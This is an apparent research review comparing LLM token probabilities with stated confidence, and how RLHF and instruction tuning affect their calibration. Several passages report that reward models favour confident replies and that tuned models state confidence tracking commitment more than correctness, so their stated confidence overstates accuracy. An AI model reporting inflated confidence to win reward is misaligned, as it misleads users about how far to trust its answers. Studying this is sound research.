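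After a bare question, the original and new answers had nearly the same average token score (0.149 and 0.157). Under the confidence prompt, which had produced only the original answers, the averages were 0.732 and 0.545. The increase was about a third smaller for the new answers than for the original ones, but it was still large.

For the new answers, too, token probability had its highest AUROC, 0.775, in the prompt that had produced them. Its AUROC was 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 after a bare question. Stated confidence in these answers had an AUROC of 0.708. So for both sets of answers, token probability from the generating prompt had a higher AUROC than stated confidence.

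Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and that the choice of context should depend on how the score will be used. A system that decides whether to show its own answer should measure the token score in the prompt that produced the answer. A system that checks answers from another source needs a threshold set using answers from that source, because their token scores will usually be lower.

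A researcher can also go wrong by scoring the reference answer instead of the model's. If the model answers "Vermeer" and the reference answer is "Rembrandt", the researcher gets the probability of "Rembrandt" rather than the model's confidence in "Vermeer". With the original prompt, this substitution lowered the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The improvement comes from using the answer key. The reference answer's average score was 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. A deployed system could not compute this score because it would need to know the right answer.

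### Grading and combining tokens

Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as right if it matched the reference or if one contained the other, so "Rembrandt van Rijn" would match "Rembrandt". They then required an exact match, leaving out TruthfulQA because almost no answer would have passed. Average accuracy on the other three datasets fell from 49% to 39%.

Stricter grading shifted the ECE gap by 0.181 when the token score came from a bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt. The shifts differed because of where the average scores sat relative to accuracy. After a bare question, the token score was usually below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so lowering accuracy brought it closer to the token score and further from stated confidence. Under the original prompt, both scores were too high, so stricter grading raised both ECEs by about the same amount.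 AUROC changed by about 0.03 in either context.

Tian and colleagues graded answers with GPT models, which accept more wordings than exact matching does. Someone who repeated their study with stricter grading and read the token probabilities after a bare question could find that token probability is better calibrated, mostly because of the grading.

Grading can also favor a score when the grading rule and the score both respond to the same irrelevant feature. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence or uncertainty scores under seven grading rules, using four models and four datasets. Changing only the grading rule changed how the scores ranked. The paper also proves that random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favoring any score, while errors correlated with a score will bias its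 AUROC.

In their experiments, answer length affected both the probability of a whole answer and its grade. The probability falls with every extra token, and ROUGE-L F1, a common measure of word overlap, also favors short answers. Length alone was a competitive confidence score under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model graded the answers. Language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend these graders, but suggest that such a grader might share a bias with stated confidence, for example towards a certain writing style.

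Answer length might explain part of the token score's large advantage over stated confidence in Huang and colleagues' 2024 comparison. Their token score was the probability of the whole answer, which tends to fall as answers get longer, and their main grading rule was word overlap, which can also vary with length. Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which reduces this problem.

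The token probability of an answer also depends on how its tokens are combined. In the earlier example of "Rembrandt van Rijn", using the first token alone would give 0.70 instead of the geometric mean of 0.65. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing how tokens were combined moved the ECE gap by 0.054 after a bare question and 0.060 after the original prompt, much less than changing the context did. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that the length-normalized likelihood often does better than a plain average of the token probabilities.

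The formula for calibration error mattered least. Replacing the usual ten-bin ECE with three methods that don't use bins changed the gap by 0.027 or less on average, and the number of reversals between contexts stayed at eight for any number of bins from 5 to 50. These results apply only to calibration error, and Merdjanovska and colleagues showed that the treatment of ties can reverse a result based on curves of accuracy against rejection.

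Kim and Kang compared the two scores in six ways, pairing each of three contexts with two methods of combining token probabilities. Even with the grading fixed, which score was better depended on these choices in 9 of the 20 settings on ECE and in 17 on AUROC.

### Larger models, base models and multiple choice

The effect of context was no smaller in larger models. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and with Ministral 3 14B. Moving from a bare question to the original prompt shifted the ECE gap by 0.306 to 0.359 on average, and the token score's AUROC rose in all 16 settings. Asking for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of a probability changed the size of the shift only slightly.

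In base models, the average shift was about half as large (0.140), and the original prompt raised AUROC in only 9 of 20 settings. This fits the idea that the effect comes partly from how chat models open their replies. But base models often ignored the requested format, and for three of the five, Kim and Kang could use only 12% to 37% of the answers.

Multiple-choice questions, where the models saw four options and replied with a letter, were the main exception. Changing the context shifted the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B it shifted the gap by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. It never changed which score had the higher AUROC. The simpler of the two prompts already told the model to reply with only a letter, so there was little uncertainty left about how the reply would begin.

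Context is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of option-letter probability in the multiple-choice studies, although it can affect letter probabilities. In Terranova and colleagues' study, examples with likelihood phrases more than doubled the ECE of letter probabilities. The chat format alone made little difference in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

The measured calibration of token probabilities can depend on how the space before the answer is handled. Many prompts end with "Answer:", and a researcher can either put a space after the colon and read the probability of "D", or read the probability of a single token that combines the space and the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models. The combined token usually gave higher accuracy, in one case by 11 points, and lower calibration error. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the ECE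 on MMLU fell from 7.4% to 1.7%. For the four models labeled as instruction-tuned, however, it changed by less than one point, which is too little to close most of the gaps between letter probabilities and stated percentages in chat models.

### What stated confidence responds to

In the experiments above, only the token score depended on the context. Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by writing an answer into the model's reply after "Guess:" and having the model fill in only the probability.

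On average, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence in the reference answer than in another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave the reference answer higher confidence in about a third of the pairs, equal confidence in 46%, and lower confidence in 22%. They could still recognize an absurd answer, stating an average confidence of 0.183 when the researchers supplied the answer to an unrelated question.

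An answer's wording sometimes affected the models' confidence more than its correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models' confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative listed. When the researchers used that alternative as the right answer, confidence was slightly higher for the plausible wrong answers than for the right ones.

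When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence as the reference answer. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, but it can't have the same cause, because Kim and Kang placed every answer in the model's turn. Their models may have favored their own answers because they rated those answers most plausible.

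### Differences between published comparisons

Kim and Kang also reviewed how other researchers obtained their token scores. From 22 candidate papers, they kept 12 that tested both kinds of confidence on particular answers and drew a conclusion about them. Some papers used more than one method, so the review covers 15 comparisons.

The score came from a prompt that asked for confidence in six of these and from one that did not in the other nine. Kim and Kang inferred the context in four cases because the paper did not state it fully. The way of combining tokens was relevant to nine comparisons, and the papers specified it for seven of them. Only five of the 12 studies linked to code for the method. One person made these judgments and changed four of them on a second reading. Kim and Kang chose the papers to show that practice varies, so the counts don't measure how common each practice is.

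Three earlier studies of short factual questions, by Ni and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues, read the likelihood of an answer under an answering prompt rather than after a bare question added later. Ni and colleagues used a single prompt for both token probability and stated confidence. Token probability usually ranked answers better than stated confidence in these studies, as it did in Kim and Kang's experiments when they used the original prompt.

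In their 2023 study, Tian and colleagues counted how often an answer appeared among ten samples, so there is no original token score to copy. Anyone who repeats the comparison with token probabilities has to choose a context and a way of combining tokens, and Kim and Kang's results show that the context alone can determine whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated.

The best guide to reading the token probability is the prompt that Tian and colleagues used to draw their samples. Kim and Kang describe the context as a bare question in their review, but the 2023 paper prints a prompt for a short guess after "Guess:". This is the confidence prompt without the request for a probability. With that wording, the token score in Kim and Kang's experiments had an average of 0.663 and an AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.149 and 0.568 after a bare question. A replication using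 token scores from a bare question would therefore give stated confidence an advantage it did not have in 2023, especially on TriviaQA, where chat models get many questions right.

Kim and Kang did not test sampled frequency, so their figures neither confirm nor refute the 2023 result. But the figures make it unsafe to restate that result as a finding about token probabilities in general.

### What a comparison should report

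Kim and Kang end with a checklist for future comparisons. Researchers should report the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer, and confirm that the token score and the grade both refer to that answer. They should also report the grading rule, how they combined the tokens, and the full text in which they read the token score, including the chat format and where the answer starts.

Researchers following the checklist should report a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, the number and type of bins, and an interval for the difference between the scores. They should claim that a change of method reversed the winner only if the interval excludes zero both before and after the change. If the model rated an answer supplied by someone else, they should give the exact wording and its source.

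### Models and prompts not covered

Kim and Kang's method requires the probability of a chosen answer in a chosen context, so all their models have public weights. There is little evidence from closed models. *I-CALM* (2026) compared stated confidence with average token probability for GPT-4o mini on PopQA and found them similarly well calibrated. Stated confidence changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt, but every version paraphrased the same request and allowed the model to decline to answer. The study doesn't show how the token score would change if the prompt contained only the question.

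Kim and Kang also used one main confidence prompt, greedy decoding, and short English answers. Other ways of asking for a percentage might change the results for stated confidence as much as context changed the results for token probability. In 2023, asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a second turn removed most of the advantage of stated confidence.

None of the models reasoned before answering, and Qwen3.5 9B ran with its thinking mode turned off. When a model does reason first, the context for its answer includes that reasoning, and it also matters which token the probability is read from. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, takes its token confidence from the first token of the reply. Its appendix warns that when a model reasons step by step, the first token's probability is not the probability of the answer it eventually gives.

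## Why might RLHF affect the two scores differently?

RLHF could make token probabilities less well calibrated because the reward pushes a model to put more probability on its favored answers than their accuracy justifies. Stated confidence might be less affected because the model writes it as separate text. The mathematics shows how the effect on token probabilities could arise, but several experiments have found that tuning makes stated confidence less well calibrated too.

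### How a reward sharpens probabilities

In its usual form, RLHF maximizes a model's average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the tuned model's probability, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximize:

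$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

At the optimum, the expression in brackets has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the total. Solving for the tuned probabilities gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a weak penalty (a small $\beta$) magnifies small differences in reward.

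Suppose the starting model is calibrated, and on some set of trivia questions it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 and one alternative 0.4. The preferred answer is right 60% of the time. If its reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds in its favor grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1.5 to about 11:

$$\frac{0.6 \times e^{2}}{0.6 \times e^{2} + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

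The preferred answer is still right 60% of the time, so the token probability is now 32 points too high, even though the model gives the same answers as before and has not learned anything false.

The example assumes that the reward carries no information about which answer is correct. If the reward model independently picked the right answer 88% of the time, a factor of 7.4 would be justified, and answers with a tuned probability of 0.92 would be right 92% of the time. RLHF makes a calibrated model overconfident only to the extent that reward differences exceed what the reward model's accuracy justifies. That could easily happen when people prefer a reply for its tone or length.

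The formula also helps explain when temperature scaling can restore calibration. If reward differences grow in proportion to the original log-odds, tuning multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, and a single temperature can reverse that. This may be roughly what happened in the model that Kadavath and colleagues corrected with a temperature of 2.5. But if the reward difference is always 1, as in the example, tuning raises all the log-odds by the same amount. No single temperature can reverse that, because restoring 0.92 to 0.6 takes a temperature of about 5.9, while restoring 0.985 to 0.9 takes only 1.9.

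This describes the end point of ideal training, which real training only approximates. It shows that RLHF can sharpen probabilities, but not that RLHF caused the miscalibration in any particular chat model.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute miscalibration to a related effect called preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would favor the first 70% to 30%, but tuned models tend to favor it more strongly.

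The formula predicts this even if the reward model is accurate. The difference in reward between two replies is usually the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, which is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ here. If the two replies are equally likely before tuning, the tuned model gives the preferred one a probability of 0.70 with $\beta = 1$, 0.84 with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost 1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

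Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option letter whether or not that option is correct. They tested four open models on a mixture of questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets. Three of the models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies without a separate reward model but has the same optimum as RLHF. The table shows the ECE of the option-letter probabilities.

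| Model | As released | After temperature scaling | After training on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error. The rest may remain because tuning shifted some questions more than others, though it could have other causes. Training each model on 3,000 similar questions with their correct answers (last column) reduced the error further and slightly raised accuracy. GPT-4 preferred the retrained models' replies to the originals' between 46% and 62% of the time. A model can therefore write replies that people like without being overconfident in option letters.

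The study is weaker evidence about the cause. Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration universal among preference-tuned models, but they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent. They also describe Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers trained it only on example conversations. Its ECE of 0.142 suggests that a chat model can become overconfident without preference tuning.

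### Instruction tuning or RLHF?

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, cannot show which stage of training harmed calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They started with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, trained it on instructions paired with replies, and then applied RLHF. They measured the calibration of token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

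Instruction tuning caused most of the loss in calibration. The loss was largest with Alpaca, a set of replies generated by an OpenAI model, and smaller with OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Further passes through the same examples generally made calibration worse. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration error rose quickly in later passes.

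A likely reason is that each instruction in an instruction-tuning dataset comes with a single reply. The training loss keeps falling as the model moves more probability onto that reply, even if many others would have been just as good. The pretraining corpus is so large and varied that a model cannot easily memorize it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of replies matters, because the Alpaca replies were more alike than the OpenAssistant ones, but they did not test the effect of variety separately.

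RLHF then caused no significant further loss of calibration, even after three passes. This counts against rewards being the main cause, but the test was limited. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They had already found that LoRA prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have reduced the damage from RLHF as well. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the experiment covered only one small model.

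Their result is consistent with Vicuna being overconfident after supervised training alone. Researchers therefore have good evidence that tuning as a whole harms the calibration of token probabilities, and a sound argument for how RLHF could contribute. They don't yet know how much of the harm in commercial chat models came from RLHF.

### Does stated confidence escape?

The 2023 study by Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only in tuned models, so it can't show that tuning left the calibration of stated confidence intact. If tuning raised the ECE of the token score from 0.05 to 0.30 and that of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.20, stated confidence would be the better calibrated score in the tuned model even though tuning had doubled its ECE. Zhu and colleagues similarly noted at the time that a study of closed models could not show how training affects calibration.

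The sharpening formula applies to whole replies, including the percentage in a reply such as "Rembrandt, 90%", so it gives no reason to expect stated confidence to be exempt. Suppose a model states 90% after half its answers and 60% after the rest, for an average of 75%. If replies with "90%" earn 1 more in reward than replies with "60%" and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tuned model will state 90% after 88% of its answers, and its average stated confidence will rise to 86%, while its accuracy may stay the same.

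Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Between two copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently favored the one with the high score. This was reasonable for good replies, but it happened with bad ones too. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than before.

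The test compared scores that were far apart, and a preference for 8 over 2 does not imply a preference for 95% over 75%, which is closer to the difference that matters in a chat model.

Leng and colleagues also compared models just before and just after preference tuning, so instruction tuning cannot explain any difference between them. On CommonsenseQA, two models with only supervised training gave a wide range of confidence scores. Their preference-tuned versions, one trained with standard RLHF and the other with DPO, mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. In the main experiments, which used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, standard RLHF generally improved accuracy but raised the ECE of stated confidence and lowered its AUROC.

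To test whether the reward was responsible, they changed it. One version retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Another kept the reward model and adjusted its output. If $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, $\bar{r}$ a running average of past rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward was:

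$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

A reply that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a reply that scores 1 point below average, the gain and loss are reversed. These adjustments don't use an answer key, so the model learns to match its confidence to the reward model's scores rather than to whether its replies are correct.

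Both changes lowered the ECE of stated confidence compared with standard RLHF, with little or no loss of accuracy. On grade-school math problems, the retrained reward model reduced Llama's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. A control model trained with the same requests for confidence but an ordinary reward model was worse calibrated than the models trained with either change. This is good evidence that the reward can shape stated confidence.

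It is less clear how standard RLHF worsened the calibration of stated confidence in these experiments, because the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to favor. Perhaps the reward model favored a confident tone, and this also raised the language model's confidence scores, but Leng and colleagues did not test this.

Contrary to the usual explanation, experiments that separate the training stages suggest that RLHF harms the calibration of stated confidence more than that of token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning had already harmed the calibration of token probabilities and that RLHF changed it little, while Leng and colleagues found that RLHF made stated confidence less well calibrated. The two studies used different models and training methods, and neither measured both scores at every stage, so they don't prove that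 RLHF harms stated confidence more. But they make it difficult to argue that RLHF leaves stated confidence unaffected.

### Why studies disagree about base models

The largest comparison of base and tuned models also found that tuning harmed both scores. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 base models and 14 tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models chose between listed answers in eight tasks, such as judging grammar or answering MMLU questions, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

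The ECE of stated confidence was 0.191 for the base models and 0.287 for the tuned ones. The ECE of the option probabilities was between 0.129 and 0.140 for the base models, depending on the prompt, and 0.286 for the tuned ones. The option probabilities were better calibrated by about 0.05 to 0.06 before tuning, but the two scores were about equal afterward. Tuning worsened both scores but harmed the option probabilities more, so stated confidence improved relative to them, as the 2023 explanation would predict.

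Terranova and colleagues found, by contrast, that tuning improved the calibration of stated percentages. The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two solved examples with middling confidence scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5. They gave the tuned models written instructions and a single sample score of 2. Terranova and colleagues gave no solved examples when they asked for a percentage, so a base model had to work out what to write from the instructions alone. In Kim and Kang's experiments, base models often ignored the requested format. If a base model writes numbers that have little to do with the question, tuning can improve its calibration just by teaching it the task.

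The examples could have made the base models in Zhang and colleagues' study look better calibrated than they were. Those models had a chance-corrected accuracy of about 0.41, which means roughly 70% on a question with two options and 56% on one with four. A model that copied a confidence of 6 out of 10 from the examples would therefore have looked fairly well calibrated. Most models probably did not copy, because the average stated confidence was still 8.4 out of 10 in a follow-up test of three models that used the same kind of examples. High scores in the examples did raise the models' own scores, but the effect on the ECE is unknown.

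The base model's starting confidence probably matters more. Proskurina and colleagues asked base and tuned models for their confidence in the same way, and the tuned models stated higher confidence on average in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Whether this increase improved calibration depended on how far the base model's stated confidence had been from its accuracy. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

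| Dataset | Accuracy, base | Stated confidence, base | ECE, base | Accuracy, tuned | Stated confidence, tuned | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.822 | 0.492 | 0.330 | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.708 | 0.468 | 0.240 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.159 |
| MMLU | 0.641 | 0.482 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.918 | 0.237 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged about 48% on every dataset, and the tuned model's averaged about 91%. Tuning therefore seems to have improved calibration on easy science questions, where accuracy is closer to 91%, and harmed it on MMLU, where accuracy is closer to 48%. In every row, the ECE is within one point of the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so these changes in ECE give almost no information about whether the model became better or worse at recognizing its mistakes.

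Tuning raises stated confidence, which could reconcile the results of the larger studies. The rise increases the error of models that were already overconfident and reduces the error of models that were underconfident. It also increases the error when models rate every option, as in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study. Some of the percentages in Terranova and colleagues' study were implausibly low, so raising them could have reduced the error. But they did not report average stated confidence separately for base and tuned models, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

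### Do the two scores carry different information?

Growing evidence suggests that stated confidence is partly separate from token probability. If it were just a noisy report of token probability, any harm RLHF did to the calibration of token probability would also affect stated confidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well each confidence score predicts whether a model's answer is right and whether the model later chooses to give that answer. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, in a new prompt, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

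In four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the option-letter probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across all eight models in the study and several ways of asking. The token score showed no reliable difference between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

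That difference alone is weak evidence, because a model might simply withhold any answer when its stated confidence is below 70%. Stated confidence would then predict the decision perfectly, however well or badly it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token score could account for. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the part of the token score that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

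In these multiple-choice tests, stated confidence thus contained information that the token score did not, but that extra information was not about correctness. Kumaran interprets it as a readiness to commit to the answer. Stated confidence could also be an often mistaken attempt to judge correctness. This would produce the same results, because a model that wrongly judges an answer to be right will both state high confidence in it and choose to give it to the user. Either way, a user who reads "95%" learns more about what the model would do than about whether the answer is true.

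The results are more mixed for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But it was better than the token score at identifying right answers in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. As with other reasoning models, the probability of the final letter leaves out most of the uncertainty in the reasoning.

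Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it was asked to decide. From this activity, a simple classifier could predict the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a similar classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66. Because all the models were tuned, the experiments can't show whether tuning created this pattern.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined base models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a particular weighted combination of those numbers. Miao and Ungar looked for one direction that predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another that predicted the confidence it would state. They found both in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy direction had a correlation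 of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 throughout the model (identical directions would score 1). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its own accuracy but does not express it in words. This was a base model, so RLHF cannot have caused the separation.

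The cosine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also give correlated predictions if the features they rely on tend to vary together. The cosine also depended on the method. When the researchers instead found the directions by comparing averages for high and low values, it was 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply.

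That last figure suggests that asking for an answer and a confidence together should make stated confidence less well calibrated. But in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's one-guess confidence was better calibrated when they asked for both in the same reply. The comparison is limited because the models and questions differed, and because the similarity of two internal directions does not measure calibration.

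Miao and Ungar's strongest evidence is that adding the confidence direction to the model's internal activity raised its stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. A direction taken from a base model also worked in the tuned version. It moved the average stated confidence of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%, depending on its sign and strength. So at least part of the mechanism that produces stated confidence exists before tuning and survives it.

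Tuning doesn't seem to have reduced the agreement between the two scores, which was already weak in base models. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation between stated confidence and option probability of only 0.12 in base models and 0.17 in tuned ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found closer agreement in an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF than in its predecessor without it.

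If stated confidence and token probability are only loosely connected, RLHF could distort one more than the other. This is the most plausible reason for RLHF to affect them differently, but none of these studies tests it. Even with a loose connection, stated confidence could become inaccurate, because rewards can push it up too.

A direct test would measure both scores in the same model after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning, with the same questions and solved examples each time. Versions of OLMo 2 and Tulu from each of these stages are public, so researchers could run this test without training anything new.
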